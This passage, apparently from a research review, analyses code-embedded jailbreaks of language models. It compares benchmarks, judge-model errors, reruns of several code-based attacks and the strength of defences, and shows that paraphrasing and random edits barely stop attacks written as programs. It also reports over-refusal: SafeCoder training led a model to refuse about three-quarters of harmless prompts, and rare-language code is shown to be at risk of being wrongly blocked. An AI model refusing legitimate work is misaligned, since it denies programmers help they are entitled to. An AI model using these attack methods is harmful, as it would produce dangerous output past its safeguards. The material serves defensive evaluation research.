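Llama-3.1-8B looks very safe on AdvBench and very unsafe on RMCBench. It refused least often on RMCBench, while Qwen did so on MOCHA, so no single conversion factor would make RMCBench and MOCHA scores comparable.

Researchers disagree about which requests in AdvBench concern code. Wahed and colleagues count 36, while Young and Moody count 129. Llama's 97.2% refusal rate on the set of 36 means that it failed to refuse one request.

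Overall refusal rates are also hard to compare when test sets mix requests for code and requests for knowledge in different proportions. Young and Moody cite their own unpublished tests, in which thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations but complied more often when asked for the corresponding software. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. A model that refuses 95% of knowledge requests and 45% of code requests would have an overall refusal rate of 85% on a set with four knowledge requests for every code request, and 55% on a set with the opposite mix.

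Comparisons between programming languages can mislead when the requests differ. If a researcher tests Python with requests for explanations and COBOL with requests for malicious software, COBOL will probably appear to have weaker refusal coverage even if the carrier language has no effect.

### What counts as a success

Ren and colleagues and Zou and colleagues counted only a harmfulness score of 5 as a success, while Sun and colleagues also counted a 4. If 40 of 100 answers score 5 and another 20 score 4, the attack success rate is 40% under the first rule and 60% under the second.

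Both groups also removed disclaimers and educational remarks before the judge model saw an answer. This prevents a superficial warning from making a harmful answer look safe. But Sun and colleagues used a rating guide that lowers the score for warnings, so removing them can raise a cautious answer's score. Studies that leave disclaimers in place may therefore report lower success rates for identical answers.

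Wahed and colleagues used a broader rule for MOCHA. They first searched the replies for refusal phrases and code, and counted any reply that contained code as a successful attack. A judge model rated only the replies that this search didn't settle, and even partial or indirect help counted as a success. If a model misinterprets a request and returns a harmless program, this rule can count the reply as a successful attack.

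JAWS-Bench, which tests coding agents, shows how much a stricter definition of a successful attack can change the result. In its text-only part, agents accepted 61% of the attacks on average, but only 27% led to code that ran from start to finish. The acceptance rate is closer to a measure of refusal, while the rate of working code also depends on programming skill. For a less common language such as COBOL, which many models write poorly, the gap between the two rates could be much larger.

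### Errors by judge models

Judges make mistakes even when the definition of success is agreed. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human ratings. Five of them ran on the same language model, so differences among those five came mainly from their methods. The sixth, HarmBench's judge, is a classifier trained for this task.

On a set of 400 answers that included refusals, the best judge, JADES, agreed with people 92.3% of the time. JADES breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the answer addresses each one. Two other judges, StrongReject and HarmBench, agreed with people 89.5% and 88.3% of the time. The three people who rated each answer also disagreed at times. Their agreement score was 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

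Mu also used a harder set of 330 answers, none of them outright refusals. People had classed 73 of these as successful jailbreaks. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Mu reports for the most accurate judge and for JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict.

| | JADES | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Answers counted as successes | 77 | 85 |
| Failures wrongly counted as successes | 10 | 30 |
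| Successes missed | 6 | 18 |

JailbreakBench's total of 85 is fairly close to the human count of 73 only because its 48 errors partly cancel out. They might not cancel out in another set of answers.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. If α is the true success rate, T the share of real successes that the judge recognises and F the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is

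T × α + F × (1 − α)

Suppose a judge is as accurate as JADES on answers to Python prompts (T = 0.92, F = 0.04) but only as accurate as JailbreakBench on answers to Fortran prompts (T = 0.75, F = 0.12). If the true success rate is 5% in both languages, the measured rate will be about 8% for Python and 15% for Fortran. Fortran would seem to have weaker refusal coverage, even though the entire difference came from the judge. The problem is worst for well-protected models, because nearly all their answers are failed jailbreaks that the judge could wrongly count as successes.

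A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still score them differently when their true success rates are the same. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is right 80% of the time on each of two models, both with a true success rate of 50%. It measures 60% for one and 46% for the other because it makes different kinds of error on each. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which two judges repeatedly mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, an error they rarely made on other models.

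### Can judges read rare languages?

When a Fortran prompt leads to an answer in English prose, the judge can compare that answer with the original English request without understanding Fortran. The judge's errors may still differ between carrier languages, because a model that misreads a program tends to give a confused or invented answer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that common judges mistake such answers for successful jailbreaks.

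An answer written in Fortran or COBOL is harder to assess, because the judge has to work out what the program does. Mu's data can't show how often judges get this wrong, because both sets are entirely in English, including the answers to attacks written in code. The government institutes' tests in human languages give some reason for concern, since their judge model often disagreed with human raters even in Japanese, a widely spoken language.

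Judging malicious code seems difficult even without a rare language. MalwareBench, another of the thirteen sets, had experts rate 300 answers on a four-level scale. GPT-4o matched the experts' ratings about 80% of the time, Llama-3.3-70B 69% and GPT-4o-mini 67%. GPT-4o's agreement rose to about 90% when the four levels were reduced to two. A coarser scale therefore makes a judge more reliable, but it hides the difference between a vague answer and a dangerous one.

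Running the code can replace some of this reading. RedCode executes programs in an isolated environment and checks what they did, and JAWS-Bench tests whether code runs. Compilers check COBOL as strictly as Java, whereas a language model may know one much better than the other. Execution can't settle every case, because a program that fails on one small error may still contain most of what an attacker needs.

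Few test sets document how reliable their labels are. Young and Moody reviewed thirteen, and none reports a standard measure of how well raters agreed on whether models refused. Some, like MalwareBench, compared a judge's ratings with human ratings, but others relied on their authors' own labels or on automatic checks.

### Reruns of an older attack

Results also change when researchers repeat an attack. The hardest encoding that Ren and colleagues tested succeeded on 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 in 2024. When Sun and colleagues reran it for their 2026 paper, it succeeded on 4.81%. The mildest encoding's success rate fell less, from 94% to 61.35%. Sun and colleagues used the looser definition of success, which should have raised both of their rates, so the scoring threshold can't explain the drop.

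OpenAI may have changed the model behind the name GPT-3.5 between the two studies. The judge changed from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and the model settings may have differed. Sun and colleagues tested the older attack as a baseline for their own, so they had less reason to tune it carefully.

More refusals can't be the whole explanation either. With the hardest encoding, GPT-3.5's answers had an average harmfulness score of 2.15. Even if every successful answer scored 5, the failed ones must have averaged about 2. Refusals score 1 and failed answers can score no higher than 3, so at least half of all the answers weren't refusals. GPT-3.5 apparently gave many weak, general or irrelevant answers, perhaps because it misread the program.

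For GPT-4o with JavaScript-style queries, the attack succeeded on 15.77% of requests and the average score was 1.65. The same calculation gives an average of between 1.0 and 1.2 for the failed answers, so nearly all of them received the score for a refusal. Both success rates are low, but only GPT-4o's is good evidence that the model refused.

Liang and colleagues also reran the attack by Ren and colleagues on eight newer models, with 50 requests each. It succeeded on an average of 28.25% of requests, ranging from 4% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 6% on GPT-5's chat version to 62% on Llama 3.1 70B. Because the results vary so much, the average depends heavily on which models are included. Without the two Llama models, it would have been 20%.

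Zou and colleagues quote an earlier success rate of 89% for the attack on GPT-4o. Liang and colleagues measured 36%, and Sun and colleagues measured between 21% and 44%, depending on the encoding. The two reruns are fairly close, which suggests that the earlier figure no longer describes the model. But the name GPT-4o covers more than one version, and the studies used different judges.

Testing an open-weight model would help separate these explanations, because its weights stay the same once downloaded. If the old attack still succeeded as often as before on the same copy of Llama-2-7b, the decline on GPT-3.5 would probably be due to changes in GPT-3.5. If the attack succeeded less often on Llama-2-7b too, the two studies must have run or scored it differently.

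These reruns show that an old result in one language can't be compared with a new result in another. Someone who measured 30% success in Fortran today and compared it with the 84% that Ren and colleagues reported for Python would conclude that Fortran was much safer. But rerunning the Python test today might give 5%, which would reverse the conclusion.

### Designing a sound test

A sound test would put the same set of harmful requests into every programming language studied. Python, C, Fortran and COBOL would cover a wide range from common to rare. Each language needs several independently written program designs. Programmers who know each language should check that the programs look natural and that matching versions produce the same output. Any English instructions around the program should stay identical.

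When success rates are near 50%, a test would need about 390 requests per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points between two languages. It would need fewer if the languages were compared request by request, and more if the set contained near-duplicates.

Researchers also have to measure comprehension separately in each language. They can place harmless requests, such as one for a bread recipe, in the same programs and count how often the model answers the right question. Suppose it understands 95% of the harmless requests in Python and 80% in Fortran, while attacks succeed on 19% and 24% of the harmful ones. Dividing the attack success rate by the comprehension rate gives 20% for Python and 30% for Fortran, so the difference in refusal is 10 percentage points, compared with 5 in the raw rates. This correction assumes that the model understands harmful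 and harmless programs equally well.

The harmless requests also show whether a model refuses prompts just because their format is unfamiliar. If it refuses 40% of harmless COBOL prompts, a low attack success rate in COBOL doesn't show that it can detect harm in that language. JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 similar harmless ones, would be a convenient starting point. The harmless requests should be close to the harmful ones in subject and length, so that harm is the main difference between them.

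Researchers should give each language the same number of attempts per request and report success after every attempt. They should test all the languages during the same period, on the same dated version of each model and with the same settings. They should also publish the individual scores, so that others can apply a different threshold or compare languages request by request.

Human raters should assess a random sample of answers from every language without knowing which language carried the request. The sample provides separate estimates of T and F for each language, and rearranging the earlier formula then corrects the judge's result:

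α = (measured rate − F) / (T − F)

In the invented Fortran example, correcting the measured rate of 15.15% gives (0.1515 − 0.12) / (0.75 − 0.12) = 5%, which is the true rate. The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's errors. If the estimate of F from the raters' sample had been 8% instead of 12%, the corrected rate would have been about 11%. When success is rare, it may be safer to have people rate every answer that the judge counts as a success, along with a large sample of the rest.

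Raters need to know Fortran or COBOL to assess answers written in it, and they also need to understand security if the answer is malicious software. Few people know both COBOL and security. The first version of a test could avoid this problem by requesting only English prose answers, whatever the carrier language. The same raters could then assess every answer, and the test would need Fortran and COBOL specialists only to check the prompts.

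## Which defences reduce the effect

A developer can change a prompt before the model reads it, make the model restate or think over the request, train it to refuse more reliably, or have a second model check the prompt and the answer. Researchers have tried all of these against harmful requests, many written as code, but the code was almost always in Python or another common language. The results show how well a defence handles code in general. Whether it would also narrow any gap in jailbreak success between Python and Fortran depends on how the defence works.

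### Editing the prompt

Paraphrasing uses a second language model to reword the prompt. Random editing inserts or replaces characters, or overwrites a short stretch of text. The usual version, SmoothLLM, makes several edited copies of a prompt and compares the model's answers to them.

Ren and colleagues tested paraphrasing and random edits on five models, using Python prompts with their hardest encoding. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 84–86% of requests. Paraphrasing lowered the success rate by 12 points on CodeLlama-70b and by no more than six on the other models. Random edits lowered it by at most four points on four of the models, but on GPT-4-1106 it fell from 86% to between 34% and 52%, depending on the kind of edit.

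Random editing was developed against a different kind of attack, in which a computer search finds a meaningless string of characters that pushes a model towards compliance. Changing a few characters usually stops such a string from working. A program is more robust, because a language model can still recognise its purpose after an edit misspells a variable name or removes a bracket, even though a compiler may reject it. Paraphrasing fails for a similar reason, because a faithful paraphrase preserves the request. Edits might do more damage in a language that the model reads poorly, but the attack would then succeed less often because the model misunderstood the program, with no improvement in refusal.

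The large drop on GPT-4-1106 probably has little to do with the edits. SmoothLLM checks whether an answer is safe by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal", and Ren and colleagues note that GPT-4-1106 tends to use these words even in harmful answers. The check may therefore have caught harmful answers it would have missed on other models. It may also have counted some harmful answers as refusals, which would make the defence look better than it was. When Zou and colleagues applied the same three kinds of edit to QueryAttack on GPT-4-1106, the success rate was between 86% and 94%, compared with 92% before the edits.

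Sun and colleagues tested five prompt changes against MultiCodeAttack: paraphrasing, the three random edits, and splitting words into unusual pieces. On requests for malicious code, the success rate fell by only about 2.5% on average over four models. The average effect on each model ranged from a fall of 11 points for GPT-3.5 to a rise of seven for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. On requests for harmful text, the paper reports a 5.36% fall in the average harmfulness score, but that figure is doubtful because the five defended scores for Qwen3-32B are identical to those for a DeepSeek model, probably through a copying error. Without Qwen3-32B, the fall is about 3%.

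Repeated attempts also hide the effect of a weak defence. Suppose each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success and a defence halves that chance. Over 40 attempts, the chance of at least one success falls only from 98.5% to 87%.

The same experiment also tested an older attack that hides words in an encoding. The five changes lowered its success rate by more than 27% on average, about ten times the drop for MultiCodeAttack. This fits the idea that edits damage fragile strings much more than coherent programs.

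### Restating the request

Zou and colleagues designed a defence specifically against QueryAttack. The model identifies the request in the query, rewrites it as an ordinary sentence, and then responds to that sentence. The rewritten request resembles those in the model's refusal training.

The test used 50 requests, each written in Python, C++ and SQL styles. A request appears to count as a success in the table if any of the three styles worked.

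| Model | No defence | Paraphrasing | Random edits | Restating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 92% | 72% | 86–94% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 94% | 100% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 90% | 70–72% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 68% | 54–66% | 76% |

Restating lowered the jailbreak success rate by 64 percentage points on both GPT-4-1106 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and by 52 on Llama-3.1-8B. The paper gives the Gemini reduction as 74 points, but the success rates with and without restating differ by 64, so the average reduction across the three models is 60 points, not the reported 63.

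The six-point fall on GPT-3.5 amounts to three requests and could be due to chance. Restating the request helps only if the model follows the extra steps and then refuses the plain version. GPT-3.5 may have failed at either stage.

This defence should narrow any gap between programming languages. Once a model has restated a Fortran request in English, the number of refusals it saw in Fortran during training no longer matters. A model that misreads the program could still produce a harmless-looking restatement, but its answer would then usually address the wrong request too. Zou and colleagues did not report the defence's results by language, so this remains a prediction.

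The instructions tell the model to look for the components that QueryAttack divides a request into, so they may work less well against programs with a different design. The main results include no harmless prompts, so the rate of wrongful refusals is unknown. Restating also makes every answer longer, which adds delay and computation.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they may work out what a disguised request means without being told to. The published results seem to conflict. QueryAttack succeeded on 50% of requests to OpenAI's o1, whereas MultiCodeAttack succeeded on 98.27% of requests to o1-mini and 98.65% of those to o3-mini.

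The two tests had little in common. Zou and colleagues sent 50 requests to o1 in a fixed set of styles. Sun and colleagues tested o1-mini and o3-mini on the full set of 520 requests, using a search with up to about 40 attempts per request. They also counted scores of 4 as successes, not only 5s.

The scoring rule can explain only part of the gap. The average score on o1 was 3.66, or 183 points over 50 requests. The 25 successes, at 5 points each, account for 125 points, leaving 58 for the other 25 requests. At most 11 of these can have scored 4, since the other 14 must have scored at least 1 each. Counting scores of 4 as successes would raise the rate on o1 to at most 72%, still far below 98%. The rest of the gap must come from the search, the models, the judge or the requests, and the published figures are not enough to separate these causes.

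The 50% on o1 is well below the 96% that Zou and colleagues measured on GPT-4o, but the models differ in more than reasoning, and neither study compared the same model with and without it.

The topics a model has learned to reason about may matter more than whether it reasons. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a short safety analysis before each answer. The model first learned from examples that cited the relevant security rules and led to answers that passed automatic checks. Reinforcement learning then rewarded safe and useful answers on a wider range of tasks.

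PurpCode-32B resisted disguised requests for help with cyberattacks better than Qwen3-32B, which also reasons before answering. Against one automated search, PurpCode-32B resisted 95.7% of attacks and Qwen3-32B resisted 14.1%. Against an attack spread over several messages, the rates were 87.8% and 70.1%. Both models had the same safety instructions but different starting points, so the training method may not account for the whole difference. The attacks mostly used prose or altered text, so it is unclear how well PurpCode-32B's safety analysis would work on a request carried in a program.

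### Training on more kinds of refusal

If refusal is weak because training covered too few kinds of input, the direct remedy is to train on more kinds. Wahed and colleagues trained nine open models on about 10,000 malicious coding prompts from MOCHA, mixed with 10,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve the models' programming skill. They tested the models on four sets of requests from other sources.

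The paper's main reported result is a gain of "up to 32.4%" in rejection rate. Its table lists this figure as the average gain on one outside set, MaliciousGPT, but the nine models' individual gains average about 25 points. Gains on that set varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing 22.2% of requests to 84.4%, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B stayed at 95.6%. On AdvBench, most of the models already refused every request, so there was little room for improvement.

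Wahed and colleagues also excluded one category of malware, logic bombs (code that lies dormant until triggered), from the training data. Refusal of requests in that category still rose by about 23 points on average, compared with 28 on a test set drawn from the categories in training, so refusal evidently extended to a new kind of harm. But because all the prompts were in English, the experiment doesn't show whether refusal also extends to a new carrier language.

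The same design would work for programming languages. Researchers could train a model to refuse harmful requests embedded in Python, Java and C code, then test it on requests embedded in Fortran and COBOL. If refusal improved about as much in Fortran as in Java, developers would not need to collect examples in every rare language. No published study appears to have done this.

The nearest result, from PurpCode, concerns secure programming rather than refusal. Liu and colleagues trained their model to avoid security flaws mainly in Python, but its code also became more secure in C/C++, Java, PHP and Rust. Secure coding habits learned in one programming language can therefore transfer to others. However, these languages are all widely used, and avoiding a flaw in a harmless program is a different skill from recognising a harmful request.

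Translation could supply refusal examples in rare languages, but the results need checking. To find more Python examples of security flaws, Liu and colleagues had a model translate code from other languages. Their analysis tool confirmed a flaw in only 3% of the roughly 58,000 translated snippets. Translating a refusal example into Fortran, for example, could similarly lose the original request.

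Training a model on more refusals written in prose may not help at all. In the experiments by Chua and colleagues described earlier, such training made two small models more vulnerable to a code attack. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) reports a related failure. When the answer has to be valid code, a model that has learned to refuse only in sentences cannot express its refusal.

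CodeShield trains a model to respond safely when it can answer only in code. Training pairs each of 2,000 malicious requests with several harmless pieces of code on unrelated subjects, and the model learns to prefer these to the harmful program. It also learns to prefer an ordinary refusal whenever it can answer in prose. The table gives the attack success rate when models could answer only in Python.

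| Model | No extra training | Trained on prose refusals | Trained with CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83% | 77% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 46% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67% | 47% | 8% |

The prose training reduced successful attacks on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 28% to 5% when the model could answer freely, but the benefit hardly carried over to answers in code. On Llama-3-8B, it lowered attack success by 45 percentage points when the model could answer freely and by 20 when it could answer only in code. On Qwen2.5-7B, the reductions were 38 and 39 points, so the benefit carried over in full. CodeShield's protection held up fairly well when an attacker adapted to it, with attacks succeeding at most 13% of the time. After the training, Llama-3-8B solved 47% of ordinary coding tasks on the first try, down from 54%, while Qwen2.5-7B improved slightly.

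This experiment varied the form of the answer and kept the requests in English, so it is only indirect evidence about carrier languages. It suggests that developers can easily repair a gap once they know about it and train directly on the missing form of answer. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack in Python, C++ and Java, but the defence only in Python. Repeating the defence test in C++ and Java would be a simple first check of whether such training carries over to other programming languages.

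Later training can also undo refusal. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, studied code models after further training on harmful data. The models complied with harmful requests even though their internal activity still clearly marked the requests as harmful. Some also initially favoured refusing but didn't sustain it. The proposed defence, SAFEHOLD, keeps the model's first word close to the original safe model's choice and trains it on complete refusals, so that it doesn't drift into compliance halfway through. Organisations that adapt a model to their own old code, such as a bank training one on its COBOL programs, don't intend to use harmful data, but it would still be sensible for them to test refusal again afterwards.

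### Checking prompts and answers

A classifier is a separate model that decides whether a text is harmful. It can read the prompt, the answer or both, and it can block an answer even when the main model fails to refuse.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one such system for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic generated training examples from a written list of allowed and forbidden content, then varied them, for instance by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. With classifiers on both prompts and answers, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to less than 5%. No single way of disguising a request worked on all ten test questions.

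Detection generally improved as Anthropic added more kinds of transformation to the training data. This is encouraging for code prompts, because a developer could add programming languages to those transformations. The result does not show how well the classifiers handle Fortran, however, and a classifier that has seen few programs in a language could miss the same harmful prompts as the main model.

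Checking the answer avoids much of this problem because an answer classifier, like a judge model, doesn't need to process Fortran when the reply is in English. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model with no classifier answers 20% of harmful requests in Python and 36% in Fortran. Suppose also that a prompt classifier catches 90% of the harmful Python prompts but only 50% of the Fortran ones, while an answer classifier catches 90% of harmful answers in both cases.

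| Defence | Python | Fortran | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 36% | 16 |
| Prompt classifier | 2% | 18% | 16 |
| Answer classifier | 2% | 3.6% | 1.6 |

With the answer classifier, Fortran prompts still succeed 1.8 times as often as Python prompts, but both rates are low. The prompt classifier leaves the gap as wide as before, with Fortran prompts succeeding nine times as often.

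The advantage shrinks if the answer is also a COBOL program, or if the harmful part is hard to recognise without the request. For example, a few lines of code may look innocent until a reader knows what they are for.

Some checks on a model's answers reduce the effect very little. Ren and colleagues ran the answers produced by their code attack through OpenAI's moderation service, which lowered the attack's success rate by eight points on CodeLlama-70b and by no more than two on four other models. This is possibly because the service checked mainly for content such as hate, sexual material and violence, whereas many of the test requests were for instructions on committing crimes.

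Newer systems may also have weak output checks. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from the outside and inferred that defences at the output stage were the weakest.

Classifiers also combine well with training. Wahed and colleagues added a check that reads all of a user's messages and forces a refusal if together they look malicious. On their main test set, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B refused 60% of attacks on its own, 69.5% with the check, and 91% with both the check and the MOCHA training. The check did not change scores on ordinary programming tests.

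### Harmless code refused by mistake

Refusing every program would protect a model from code jailbreaks but make it useless to programmers. Liu and colleagues tested for excessive refusal with 750 harmless prompts that resemble requests for help with cyberattacks. They applied their own method and two older ones, SafeCoder and ProSec, to the same 14-billion-parameter model. Both older methods aim mainly to make a model write secure code.

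| Extra training | Harmless prompts answered | Safe replies to malicious requests | Coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 99.1% | 79.9% |
| SafeCoder | 26.3% | 99.5% | 48.8% |
| ProSec | 94.3% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| PurpCode | 97.9% | 96.2% | 82.4% |

After SafeCoder training, the model refused nearly three-quarters of the harmless prompts. Its rate of safe replies to malicious requests rose by 0.4 points, from a level already close to the maximum. PurpCode training made the model answer more of the harmless prompts than before, so a model can become safer without refusing more of them.

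The reward design seems to have helped. At first, the model learned that writing no code always counted as secure. Liu and colleagues then gave full reward on secure-programming tasks only for answers that contained secure code, and 0.8 for refusals. They also trained the model on ordinary security questions and penalised it for refusing to answer them.

Instructions added to a coding agent's prompt can also make it refuse harmless tasks. *SkillShield* (2026) tested its own safety instructions and five existing defences on 731 harmless software tasks. None of the existing defences caused a refusal on safety grounds. Most versions of SkillShield's instructions caused refusals in no more than five tasks (0.68%), but one version reached 16.3% on a Qwen3 model. That version used general warning signs drawn from past failures, and harmless tasks can show the same signs. The equivalent version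 written in advance caused refusals in only 0.27% of tasks. Instructions written in advance usually named specific command patterns, which harmless tasks seldom contain.

A rule that treats unfamiliar code as suspicious would most affect people who maintain legacy systems, because models are trained on few old COBOL and Fortran programs. The subject matter may also raise suspicion, since COBOL programs move money between accounts and delete records, and some Fortran programs simulate explosions or the spread of toxic gases for legitimate reasons. No published study seems to have measured how often safety systems wrongly refuse this kind of work.

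An overall refusal rate would not show how often a filter wrongly refuses prompts in a rarely used language. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its system increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. If COBOL made up 0.1% of a service's traffic and a new filter wrongly refused a fifth of it, the overall refusal rate would rise by only 0.02 percentage points, but a COBOL maintainer who sends 50 prompts a day would have ten of them refused.

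Harmful requests in COBOL are also likely to be rare, so even an accurate filter would block mostly harmless ones. Suppose one in 10,000 COBOL prompts is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of a million prompts, it would block 9,999 harmless ones and 95 harmful ones, a ratio of about 105 to 1.

Counting only outright refusals could still understate the burden. The rating guide in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how the wording of refusals in training affects wrongful refusals, also counts a reply as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the main information. For example, general advice about data security doesn't help a programmer who is trying to repair a payroll system.

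Developers could block fewer legitimate requests by applying the strictest checks only to prompts that use a program to ask for prose. Programmers who maintain legacy code mostly want it explained, corrected or translated, and they have little reason to write a chemistry question as a COBOL program. The filter would leave most of their work alone, but it would do nothing about requests for malicious software. Explanations of code are also prose, so the filter would have to distinguish a question about a program from a question hidden inside one.
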